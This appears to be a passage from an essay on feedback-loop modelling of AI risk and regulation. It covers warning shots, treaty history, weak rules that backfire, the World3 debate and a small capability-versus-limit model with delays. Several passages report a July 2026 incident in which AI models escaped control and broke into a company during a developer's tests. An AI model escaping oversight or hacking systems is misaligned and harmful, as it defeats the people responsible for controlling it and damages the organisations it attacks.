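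Pessimists expect people to explain warning shots away or draw the wrong lesson from them. They point out that, to be an effective warning, an incident must come early enough to matter, be sudden and shocking, clearly involve AI, and turn people against further development. An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking, but investigators might never trace it to AI (they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from), and people would want AI's help in ending it. Cyberattacks are so familiar that a new one may not shock people.

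The aftermath of July partly supports the pessimists. Hugging Face said that restrictions on commercial AI models had hindered its defence, and Covino and colleagues recommend giving defenders better access to models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI argued that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. These are reasonable responses to a break-in, but they all mean using more AI. However, many pessimists count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective restraints on the development of superintelligence, which is a very high bar. A law on testing and reporting would not meet it but could still reduce the hazard.

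The fourth view is that society can act without a disaster. Its best argument is that an AI system that might kill everyone threatens politicians personally, unlike the industries people usually compare AI with. Politicians could wait for a disaster before regulating factories because their own lives weren't at stake, but they should treat such a system more like a possible war. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. Job losses could also turn voters against AI without any accident.

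The nuclear example only partly supports this view, because governments that foresaw the bomb's power raced to build it. Many people also change their minds only when something happens that they can picture. Still, the view identifies a gap in models where incidents are the only source of concern. Such a model can't produce a law in a run without incidents, but California passed SB 53 before the July incident.

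A model can represent these four views as different settings of the same few links. The first gives incidents a strong effect on concern. The second multiplies that effect by a stock of preparation, and the third makes it weak, or weaker with each further incident. The fourth adds other sources of concern. Forecasters disagree even about whether a warning shot should raise or lower the estimated risk, so a modeller should run all four versions instead of choosing one.

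### Disasters that did and did not lead to international agreements

Disasters in other fields suggest why some warning shots lead to action and others do not. The table covers the step from disaster to international cooperation, which is usually harder to achieve than a national law.

| Event | International result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, US, 1979 | No treaty | |
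| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty that phased out 98% of the chemicals responsible | Two years |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, Soviet Union, 1986 | Two binding conventions, on early warning and on assistance | Five months |
| SARS epidemic, 2003 | Stronger international health regulations | Two years |
| Fukushima nuclear disaster, Japan, 2011 | A non-binding action plan | |
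| Ebola epidemic, West Africa, 2014 | No new binding agreement | |
| COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 | A binding pandemic agreement without enforcement powers or US participation | About five years |

Severity doesn't explain which accidents lead to treaties. Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but only Chernobyl led to treaties. Its fallout drifted over much of Europe, and nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and included the Soviet Union as a member. Creating such a body would probably have taken years.

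The ozone treaty came soon after the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, but scientists had suggested the danger in 1974, and the chemical industry had successfully resisted regulation for a decade. By the time of the discovery, the UN's environment programme had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, which turned it from a powerful opponent of regulation into a supporter.

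Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led the US nuclear industry to set up a body whose members inspected each other's plants. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied this arrangement. An incident that seems to fail as a warning can still add to the stock of preparation, which makes the next incident more effective at prompting action. A model that resets after every failed warning would leave out this effect.

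AI in 2026 has few of the advantages that helped in 1986 and 1987. It has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the leading AI countries are rivals. The July incident resembles Three Mile Island more than Chernobyl because it caused alarm without physical harm and exposed gaps that one country could fix alone.

The seven cases are a reasonable guide to which variables a model should contain, but a poor basis for setting their values. Researchers chose the cases because they are well known, and identified the conditions for success after they knew the outcomes. With about five conditions (an existing institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, political agreement and a ready solution) and only seven cases, several explanations would fit equally well.

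### Reactions that run the other way

The same incident can also strengthen the case against regulation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium on AI development in September on the grounds that "we will lose our edge to China". At the Senate hearing, Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

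Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let uncontrolled AI agents loose in its own economy. This is a good reply to the claim that China would tolerate rogue agents, but a weaker one to the claim that China would keep making its AI more capable, since a government can do that while controlling how people use it.

When AI models break into a company, the incident shows both that developers can't fully control them and that they are very good at hacking. The lack of control supports the case for regulation, but the hacking ability may persuade a rival state to develop AI faster. A feedback-loop model should therefore have two arrows from such an incident, one to the danger people perceive and one to the advantage they expect from being ahead in AI. The relative strength of these arrows may depend on the type of incident. For example,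 fatal advice from a medical AI shows danger but no capability that a rival would want.

Lobbying can weaken a law before it passes, but an incident can change lobbyists' positions as well as legislators'. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that pressure from the technology industry diluted SB 53 before it passed, and that the final version dropped safety and liability provisions. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August 2026, after its models escaped, the company asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

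OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger. It may also want rules that bind its competitors, or hope to shape a law that now looks unavoidable. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind. A modeller has to decide whether OpenAI's new position will last, which depends on its motive, but doesn't have to settle what that motive is.

A new federal law could also weaken regulation by replacing stricter state laws, so the number of laws passed is a bad measure of how strict regulation is. Roll Call reports that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, which has made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats.

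### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Even a rule that survives lobbying can do harm if it is weak and applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the system, for instance into a medical chatbot, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

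In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two firms split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5. Beyond that point, adding more safety would cost a firm more than its half of the extra revenue.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer realises that the specialist must meet this standard whatever the developer does, so it adds no safety, saves the whole cost and still collects half the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum, which leaves the product less safe than it was without the rule.

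| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Finished product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Finished product must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, finished product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

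If the firms split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer does better by contributing as before. Minimums above 0.5 can't backfire, since they exceed what the firms would have achieved without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in this version of the model however the firms divide the revenue, unless one firm takes it all.

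The bottom row shows the more hopeful result. When the rule binds both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. A private agreement could not have achieved this, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would profit from doing less than it promised, and a law removes that incentive. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation, which gives a less cynical reading of OpenAI's request.

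The result depends on where a rule applies, and the American proposals of 2026 mostly apply to developers. The July incident also happened during a developer's own tests, before any specialist was involved. The backfiring model is therefore a poor description of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. It is more relevant where legislators regulate particular uses of AI, such as medicine or hiring, rather than the underlying systems. It also concerns safety that customers pay for, which may not include protection against catastrophe.

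Lobbying can combine with this mechanism to turn a good law into a harmful one. In the example, a minimum of 0.6 for the finished product would raise safety to 0.6. If lobbyists persuaded legislators to settle for 0.45, safety would drop to 0.45, below the 0.5 that the firms would have chosen without a law. A modeller who represents dilution by shrinking a law's benefit towards zero would miss this harm.

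### Why a smooth incident rate misleads

Many simulations turn incidents into a steady flow, such as 0.2 serious incidents a year. This kind of average works well for events like car accidents, which happen thousands of times a day. But serious AI incidents are rare and very uneven, and the response to them often has a threshold. A steady flow can therefore show regulation growing a little each year, when a legislature may actually do nothing until a serious incident leads it to pass a law.

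Suppose each incident adds 100 points of public concern, concern halves every year, and a law passes once concern reaches 60. If a model treats incidents as a smooth flow of 0.2 a year, they add 20 points annually. Concern rises from 20 to 30 to 35 and levels off just below 40, so no law passes. If the model instead gives each year a 20% chance of one whole incident, the first incident raises concern to 100 and the law passes. This happens in 89% of runs over ten years. The two versions have the same average number of incidents but give nearly opposite forecasts.

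The timing of incidents also matters. If legislators act only when concern stays above 60 for two years in a row, one isolated incident is no longer enough, because concern falls to 50 by the second year. Passing the law then takes two incidents no more than two years apart, which happens in time in about 39% of ten-year runs. The other runs may have just as many incidents, but too far apart to keep concern above 60 for long enough.

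Averages also hide differences in the size of incidents. If 99 incidents each cause $1 million of damage and one causes $10 billion, the average is about $101 million, which is not close to the damage from any of them. The public and regulatory response will depend mostly on whether and when the large one happens during the forecast period.

It is better to draw incidents at random in each run, giving each one a size, a chance of disclosure and a chance that somebody traces it to AI. The simulation then has to run thousands of times, because one run may contain an early, well-documented incident and the next none. The modeller should keep the runs separate and report how many led to a law and how long it took. Averaging concern across runs before applying the threshold would repeat the original mistake.

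## Choosing what the model includes: the dispute over World3

A modeller who has equations for research, racing and regulation still has to decide which other feedback loops to include. Leaving a loop out is the same as setting its strength to zero, so every omission affects the result. Economists and system dynamicists have argued about such omissions since the early 1970s, when Forrester and his colleagues published two models of the whole world economy.

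### From World2 to World3

In 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists worried about the effects of economic growth. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he sketched a world model on the flight home and had a working version, World2, within weeks. He published it in *World Dynamics* (1971). His former student Dennis Meadows then led a team at MIT that built a more detailed version, World3, for the Club of Rome. The team presented its results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), with Donella Meadows as lead author.

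World3 treats the world as a single region with five sectors.

| Sector | Main stock | Effect on the other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People, by age group | More people need more food, goods and services |
| Industry | Factories and machines | Supplies farms and services, uses up resources, pollutes |
| Agriculture | Farmland | Less food per person raises the death rate |
| Nonrenewable resources | All fuels and minerals, combined | As the stock shrinks, extraction takes more capital |
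| Pollution | All lasting pollutants, combined | Shortens lives and reduces harvests |

Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more of the machines that go into new factories. Deaths and machine wear counteract this growth. The planet's limits work through further balancing loops. For example, a larger population has less food per person, which raises the death rate.

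The model has about 150 equations, of which only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. American Scientist's columnist, who rewrote the program line by line, found most of the complexity in the remaining equations, which carry information from one part of the model to another. Population can change only through births and deaths, but no such physical rule constrains these information links. Life expectancy, for instance, depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. The team multiplied the four effects together and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. They could have added the effects instead, and a collapse in health services would then have reduced life expectancy much less.

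### Why doubling the resources did not prevent collapse

The team's "standard run" covers 1900 to 2100 and assumes no major change in people's values or in how the economy works. By 1970 the simulated economy has used only about 5% of its resources. Industry keeps growing and uses up the best deposits, so more of its capital has to go into extraction and less into new factories. Eventually investment no longer replaces the machines that wear out, and industry shrinks. Farms lose the fertiliser and fuel they depend on. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, then falls as food and medical care run short. In the version the team documented in 1974, industrial output per person peaks around 2015 and population around 2030, at seven billion. In the book, the team warned readers not to take the exact timing seriously, but many ignored the warning.

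The team had assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. But if use grows by 4% a year, that supply lasts only 60 years, and doubling it adds 16 more. In the model, doubling the resources also lets industry grow until it produces more pollution than nature can absorb. Deaths then rise and harvests fall. The team went on to add other improvements, starting in 1975.

| Improvements, with resources doubled | What ends growth |
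|---|---|
| Recycling cuts the new resources needed per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, and pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
| Both, and farm yields double | Pollution, because industrial output quadruples |
| Both, and every birth is a wanted one | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| All four improvements | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution together |

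The team concluded that the system's basic behaviour was growth followed by collapse, and that technology alone would only postpone the collapse. In their simulations, the world avoided collapse when people also deliberately limited population and capital.

Each improvement in the table happens once, while industry keeps growing by a percentage every year. If industry grows by 4% a year, it quadruples in 35 years, which cancels a one-time cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level. In 1973, two economists from the research institute Resources for the Future told the US Congress that the team had biased its case by letting population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while technology improved only in single steps.

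### Nordhaus's critique and Forrester's reply

The Yale economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in his 1973 article "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". World2 connects 43 variables through 22 nonlinear relationships, and he wrote that not one of them was "drawn from actual data or empirical studies". Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, quotes this charge and the reply to it in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018).

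Nordhaus made three more specific complaints in an interview that Oltmans (1974) published in *On Growth*. He said Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. Forrester had also assumed no technical progress, although the output from a given amount of labour, capital and land had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. Finally, nobody in the model reacts to scarcity. Prices don't rise as resources run out, firms don't recycle or switch materials, and governments don't step in where prices fail, as with clean air.

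Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, answered Nordhaus's complaint about population. Nordhaus had taken one curve from World2, which gives the effect of wealth on the net birth rate when food, crowding and pollution stay constant. He had compared it with figures from real countries, where all of these vary at once. Suppose wealth alone adds one percentage point to population growth, but the crowding that comes with it subtracts 1.5 points. The populations of richer countries will then grow half a point more slowly, even though the curve for wealth slopes upwards. When Forrester and his colleagues ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as they had in reality.

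This is a good answer to the claim that the data contradict the curve, but it doesn't show that the curve is right. A different effect of wealth combined with a different effect of crowding could produce the same overall decline. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs places where wealth or crowding changed without the other, which is the kind of statistical work Nordhaus had asked for. Agreement between birth rates and income also doesn't show whether Forrester was right to leave out prices and technical progress.

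Bardi defends the wider method by comparing Forrester to Newton, who proposed a law of gravity first and then checked it against the planets. But Newton's law passed a demanding test by reproducing the precise orbits of several planets. Forrester and the World3 team had one history of fairly smooth growth to check their models against, and many different models could match it. Donella Meadows later wrote that such a match isn't hard to achieve and didn't much impress her.

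The complaint about missing data is weaker against World3 than against World2. *The Limits to Growth* explains where three of World3's hundred or so causal links came from.

| Link in World3 | Evidence the team gave |
|---|---|
| Richer people use more resources, up to a plateau | Steel use per person in various countries in 1968, and a long record of US steel and copper use |
| Richer families want fewer children | Surveys on family size in 17 countries, and an economist's theory of why it falls |
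| Pollution shortens lives | Almost no global data |

For the pollution link, the team drew several possible curves, tried each in the model and found that the choice made little difference to the overall pattern. They settled on one in which ten times the 1970 level of pollution has almost no effect and a hundred times has a large one. They argued that a best guess is less wrong than leaving pollution out, which would amount to assuming that it never harms anyone. The critics could make the same argument for including prices and technical progress.

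### The Sussex group and adaptation

Cassen and Cointe (2022) describe the dispute over World3 in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*. Researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit had early access to the model's technical documentation and published a book-length critique, *Models of Doom*, in 1973. They argued that World3's representation of capital leaves out flexible responses to changing circumstances, which makes overshoot and collapse the model's typical behaviour. Marie Jahoda, a member of the group, wrote that the model needed "an extra variable – man". The Sussex group and Nordhaus reran the models and found that small changes to the rate of technical progress could prevent the collapse.

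The World3 team replied that the model did contain responses to scarcity, although it had no variable called "price" or "technology". In a real market, a shortage raises the price, which leads people to respond. The team left out the price, so in World3 a shortage leads directly to a response, such as clearing more land or putting more capital into mining. Since real prices can be late or misleading, they thought leaving them out made the simulated world more stable than the real one.

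This addresses how fast society responds but not which responses it can make. In the standard run, each person's resource use depends on how rich they are, and scarcity doesn't change that relationship. The simulated society puts more effort into extracting what is left, but it doesn't learn to make the same goods with less copper unless the person running the model switches that on. Economists were mainly thinking of this second kind of response.

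The team built into World3 the technologies that societies had already adopted, such as modern medicine and higher-yielding crops. They added optional switches for feasible technologies that societies might or might not adopt, such as pollution control. They left out technologies nobody had invented, because they didn't want to base society's future on inventions whose side effects they couldn't assess. That rule is sensible for a cautious planner, but leaving all future inventions out of a forecast amounts to predicting that there won't be any.

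The team also pointed out, in a reply that many critics overlooked, that the optional technologies in the book's reported runs arrive at once and cost nothing. The team also tried versions in which society develops a technology only when it needs it, and has to pay for it and wait. Donella Meadows reported that these versions had much less favourable outcomes than the runs in the book. The book was therefore too optimistic in making each technology's improvement free and immediate, although it was too pessimistic in allowing only one improvement.

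### A quarter of one per cent a year

In 1992 three of the original authors published an update, *Beyond the Limits*, using a lightly revised World3. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, responded with a much smaller model. It has labour, capital, a fixed amount of land and a stock of natural resources that runs down over time. It uses a standard economic formula in which labour and capital can always make up for a dwindling resource. With his values, it reduces to

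growth of output per person = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

Here h is the yearly rate of technical progress, n is population growth, and μ is the share of the remaining resources used each year. Population growth lowers output per person because more people share the same land and resources. The 0.2 is the combined share of land and natural resources in production, and the 0.1 is the share of natural resources alone. Dividing by 0.8 accounts for capital growing along with output.

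With n at 1% and μ at 0.5%, output per person rises only if h is above 0.25% a year. The last column of the table shows the results of his formula over a century.

| Technical progress per year | Growth of output per person per year | Output per person after 100 years, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | 0.7 times |
| 0.25% | 0 | The same |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.5 times |
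| 2% | 2.2% | 9 times |

Progress in developed countries had historically been 1% to 2%. With everything else unchanged, setting progress to zero produces a slow decline, while using the historical rate produces a large increase.

Nordhaus also listed four conditions, any one of which leads to stagnation or decline if technology doesn't offset it. The first two are that production needs a natural resource that nothing can replace, or land that nothing can replace. The third is that population grows faster as incomes rise, and the fourth is that a pollutant builds up in proportion to output until it passes a catastrophic threshold. He found all four in World3, and this explains why the team's extra runs kept ending in collapse, since doubling the supply of a resource doesn't make it replaceable.

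He drew a more modest conclusion than many of the early critics. He wrote that whether technology outruns scarcity is a question about the real world, and that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed the pessimistic scenario was impossible. Prices can signal that a resource is scarce but can't create more of it. In his climate change example, if doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere were catastrophic and emissions per unit of output could never fall, world output could rise only about a quarter above its 1992 level.

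His small model also has a gap, because technical progress in it is exogenous. Scarcity doesn't speed up invention, and a society in decline doesn't cut its research budget. He showed how much the missing progress matters but didn't model the loop that would produce it.

### Some feedback, or none

The critics' main complaint was that World3 left out balancing loops. The model contains the loops that carry an economy towards its limits, but it omits or weakens several that might hold it back. *The Limits to Growth* admits part of this. It says that people's values would surely change once incomes and population began to fall, that the modelers couldn't predict how, and that the model was therefore valid only up to the point where growth ends. But people might also react to early signs of trouble, and a model without that reaction is biased even before the collapse begins.

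The opposite mistake is to leave out feedback altogether. Resources for the Future had built a model without feedback for a US government commission on population growth. It divided the economy into 185 sectors and calculated in great detail what resources a given population would use. But using a resource didn't reduce its reserves, so the simulated economy could keep consuming it whether or not any was left. Prices could rise and industries could switch materials only if the modellers had decided this in advance.

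A simple calculation shows how the two mistakes compare. Suppose an economy grows by 4% a year, starts by using one unit of a resource a year, and has 250 units in the ground.

| What the model includes | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth only | The economy uses 1,340 units in a century, over five times what exists |
| Growth and depletion | The resource runs out after 60 years |
| The same, with use per unit of output falling by 3% a year | It runs out after 125 years |
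| The same, with use per unit of output falling by 5% a year | It never runs out, because total use levels off at 100 units |

Adding one true feedback loop can make a forecast worse. The top row is badly wrong because it leaves out depletion. The second row includes depletion, so its structure is more realistic. But if people actually economise by 5% a year, the second row predicts a crisis that never comes, while the top row correctly predicts continued growth for the wrong reason.

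AI forecasts can go wrong in the same way. In the earlier five-year example, the total risk was 28% with no reaction and 66% when an incident set off a race. Suppose the incident also leads to regulation that cancels out the effect of the race. The static forecast of 28% is then right, and a more sophisticated model that includes the race but omits the regulation overestimates the risk by 38 percentage points.

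Choosing cautious values for a model's inputs doesn't correct for a feedback loop the model leaves out. The World3 team said they had used the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case, and they took this as a reason for confidence that growth would stop by 2100. But assuming a generous supply of resources can't make up for leaving out substitution. *World Modelling from the Bottom Up* (Nordhaus, 1975) criticised a similar claim about a rival model from Argentina, whose builders had assumed no technical progress, as a worst case, but seemed optimistic about energy and natural resources. Nordhaus pointed out that calling an assumption "conservative" means little unless the modeller also estimates how likely things are to turn out worse.

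### What the modellers concluded after ten years

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had completed seven global models, some of them built to refute World3. The models' builders and critics met at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria to compare what they had learned. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) reports that the participants agreed that modellers should state their biases, that nobody should expect precise predictions from a computer model of a society, and that the strongest forces shaping the future are social and political, which were also the forces the models represented worst.

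The World3 team and its critics disagreed about what to do when an important part of the system has no data. Donella Meadows, who answered for the team, would include it, relying on judgement if necessary. She argued that leaving it out implies it is unimportant, when often the one thing the modeller knows is that it matters. The danger of her approach is that guesses and measurements look the same in the program's code.

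She openly acknowledged World3's weaknesses. Some of its numbers were well-established physical or biological constants, others were statistical estimates that could easily change, and some were "pure guesses". She particularly doubted three structural assumptions: that each extra unit of capital is as productive as the last, that industrial investment receives only what is left after other needs are met, and that labour contributes little to output. The assumption about capital makes growth easier, so correcting all of World3's faults might not have produced the result its critics wanted.

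Above all, she recommended that modellers document a model fully and then give it to its "strongest ideological enemies" for testing. She thought most of the Sussex group's tests were meaningless, and they didn't change her conclusions. But she called them extremely worthwhile because they had revealed features of World3 that its builders hadn't fully understood.

More data would not have settled the whole dispute. In *The World Model Controversy* (2005), Myrtveit concludes that the two sides disagreed about theories, principles and values as well as facts. Meadows wrote that her team's method came first and shaped the question they asked. People trained to look for delays and overshoot tend to build models that overshoot, while economists look for prices. Meadows suspected that willingness to believe in low or high physical limits is closely tied to culture, ideology and even personal identity.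 Differences in training and values also shape arguments about AI risk.

### Checks for an AI model

For every reinforcing loop in a model of AI risk, the modeller should name the strongest balancing loop that a critic would add. The purpose is to find the omission that could overturn the result.

| Reinforcing loop | Balancing loop a critic would add | Evidence for its strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Experiments compete for scarce computing power | Estimates are inconclusive |
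| Rival developers speed each other up | Developers who see the danger slow down together | Public statements and theory, but no measurement |
| AI revenue pays for more chips | Developers bid up the price of chips, so each dollar buys less computing power | Chip prices are measurable, but developers' response to them is less clear |
| An incident persuades rivals to hurry | The same incident leads to regulation | One recent case, and federal law has not yet changed |

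Balancing loops need the same scrutiny from critics who expect catastrophe. If a model has regulation reducing the danger, these critics will point to lobbying, or to a rival state that speeds up while others hold back. A modeller who invites only one kind of critic will bias the model toward that critic's view.

Each added loop also needs a cost and a delay. The World3 team's runs had better outcomes when new technology was free and immediate, and a model of AI risk will be biased toward good outcomes in the same way if it assumes safety research takes effect as soon as the hazard rises.

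For every link, the modeller should name the data behind it or mark it as a guess. In the models described earlier, the link from greater efficiency to greater capability has reasonable data. The strength of the racing response and the rate at which public concern fades after an incident are guesses. The modeller should document how links combine as well as how strong each one is, because multiplying effects instead of adding them can change the outcome, as it does for life expectancy in World3. The modeller should also list the links that were considered and left out, each with a strength of zero and the reason for it.

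A critic can always propose another loop, so the modeller needs a rule for when to stop adding them. The World3 team kept an addition only if it changed the model's behaviour or made the model more credible to its users. For example, they tried dividing the population into 1, 4, 15 and 65 age groups and found that four were enough. The modeller can apply the same test to a critic's loop. If adding it barely changes the result, the modeller can leave it out and report having tried it. If it turns a high risk into a low one, the modeller should publish both versions, because the forecast depends on how strong that loop is.

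## Joining the loops: a small model worked through

The loops for research, racing and regulation share variables, so a modeller who studies each one alone can miss how they interact. In June 2026 WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues published *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, which joins many of these loops in one simulation. The four authors formed a team at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme, with a brief to map the routes to an international treaty pausing AI development and draw lessons for the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. The brief left open whether a treaty was the best policy. Still, a team with this brief will probably look harder for obstacles to a pause than for its costs, so opponents of a pause would be useful critics of the model.

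### The 2026 model for pausing AI

The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development, and "perception" contains the harms that AI does now or may do later. "Response" contains the politics, where public concern, activism and lobbying shape national and international regulation. Regulation then slows development, which links "response" back to "reality".

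| Core loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Capability | Each advance improves researchers' tools and attracts investment, which speeds up the next advance |
| Safety research | More capable AI helps researchers control AI, but also makes AI harder to control |
| Regulation | Harm and loss of control anger the public, which leads to regulation that limits capability |
| Politics | Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, and companies with money at stake obstruct it |

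None of these is a separate racing response. Rivalry enters mainly through politics, where talk of strategic competition can crowd out talk of safety.

The team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means "full AGI", and the team warns that many of its assumptions break down there. The common scale simplifies the equations, but nobody can look up whether public grievance was 0.3 or 0.6 last year. The team also replaced separate incidents with a smooth incident rate, which can hide the effect of a single shocking event.

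The team started with plain-English stories about cause and effect. Some members searched the research literature for evidence for and against each story, while the others turned the stories into diagrams and then equations. When the simulation produced something implausible, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. This is a good way to find contradictions in one's own beliefs, but it makes a plausible result very weak evidence for the model, because the team would have changed the model if the result had been implausible.

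Their main finding is that the path from AI progress to regulation has many steps, with some loss and delay at each, so anything that skips or shortens a step matters a lot. They think a step that amplifies the reaction matters even more, for instance because the public overreacts or politicians act before voters demand it. The earlier example of seven steps, each 80% effective, supports this. Making one step perfect raises the share of the reaction that gets through from 21% to 26%, while making that step double the reaction raises it to 52%. But an overreaction may also produce a law aimed at the wrong problem.

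The paper mentions the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which it discusses as a transparency bill, as an example of a measure that could shorten the delay. Two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. Besides informing the government, it would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A modeller should therefore give such a law two effects, a shorter delay and a direct limit on what developers can release.

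WillPetillo and colleagues did not run a sensitivity analysis. They call it the natural next step and say they lacked the time and tools. Without one, readers can't tell which findings depend on a few particular settings. They recommend the model as an educational resource first and as research second.

### Two stocks and a gap

The team also built a much smaller model, in which a self-reinforcing capacity grows and a limiter may or may not catch up. They reported that capacity grows exponentially if the limiter responds too weakly, grows linearly if the two rates are equal, and levels off if the limiter responds more strongly. The equations below are an illustrative reconstruction that behaves the same way, but they may differ from the team's own.

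Let C be AI capability and L the limit that regulation and other safeguards set. The gap G is the amount by which capability exceeds the limit:

G = C − L

growth of C per year = a × G

growth of L per year = b × G

The number a measures how fast uncontrolled capability produces more capability, and b measures how strongly society responds to the gap. Suppose C starts at 1, L starts at 0, and a is 0.5. With no response, capability would double about every 17 months. The table shows the results for three strengths of response.

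| b | C after 5 years | C after 10 years | C after 20 years | Gap after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 23.4 | 296 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.08 |

To see why, subtract the growth of L from the growth of C:

growth of G per year = (a − b) × G

If a is larger than b, the gap grows by a constant percentage, and capability grows with it. If they are equal, the gap stays at 1, so capability rises by 0.5 every year. If b is larger, the gap shrinks towards zero and capability levels off at b / (b − a), which here is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

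Whether capability levels off or runs away in this model depends only on which of a and b is larger, so a modeller can answer that question without knowing their exact values. Doubling the starting gap doubles all later growth, and doubling both a and b makes everything happen in half the time, but neither change can turn levelling off into runaway growth.

The dividing line matters less in a short forecast. With b at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, capability is 7.5, 6.0 and 4.9 after ten years, and 113, 26 and 10 after fifty. A forecaster concerned with the next decade should pay more attention to how far apart a and b are than to which side of the line they fall on.

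### Adding a racing response

Now suppose developers speed up because their rivals do, which raises a from 0.5 to 0.8. A response of 0.75 is no longer strong enough, so the gap grows by about 5% a year instead of shrinking by about 22%. Capability reaches 11.4 after ten years instead of 2.8, and 28 after twenty years instead of levelling off at 3.

In the racing equation given earlier, where k is how strongly each developer responds to its rival's speed, raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 requires a k of 0.375. Any k above one third pushes a past 0.75. A k of 0.3, roughly what the three-lab model implied when one lab almost stopped, would raise a only to 0.71. Capability would still level off, but at 21. Either outcome is possible because k has not been measured.

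So a racing response can do a lot of harm even while a stays below b, because the final level, b / (b − a), rises steeply as a approaches b. Regulation that seems to be working may be working far too slowly.

### Adding a delay

So far the limit has responded instantly, so the model can't overshoot. Agatstein (1997), in *Oscillating Systems II*, a teaching paper prepared under Forrester's supervision, explains why with a population of rabbits in a field. Once births equal deaths, nothing changes either rate, so the rabbits can't multiply past the number the field supports and then die back. They could overshoot only if the model had a second stock that was still changing at that point. The AI model has two stocks, but both respond only to the gap, so both stop changing when it closes.

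A delay changes this. If society takes τ years to respond, the limit grows in line with the gap as it was τ years ago:

growth of L per year = b × (G τ years earlier)

The limit doesn't move at all for the first τ years. After that, it always responds to old information, as the bather did in the shower. When b is larger than a, the gap still settles if the delay is shorter than

arccos(a / b) / √(b² − a²)

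where arccos is the inverse cosine, in radians. De Souza and Humphries (2017), in *Dynamics of a Mathematical Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Population Model*, give the general form of this result in a study of blood stem cells, whose numbers also depend on a delayed response. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.75, the formula gives 0.841 / 0.559, or about 1.5 years. With a longer delay, the swings grow instead of dying out.

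| Delay | First peak of capability | Year of the peak | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No peak | | Capability levels off at 3 |
| 1 year | 3.4 | 4.5 | Small swings die out around 3 |
| 1.5 years | 5.0 | 5.1 | Swings barely fade |
| 2 years | 8.4 | 6.5 | Swings grow |
| 3 years | About 40 | 11.1 | Swings grow |

Three years is not an extreme assumption, since California's AI safety law took almost that long.

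The two-year case shows how the overshoot happens. In year 6.5 the limit reaches capability, so the gap is zero. But the limit's growth depends on the gap two years earlier, which was about 3, so the limit keeps rising by more than 2 points a year. The gap becomes negative, and the equation for C then makes capability fall.

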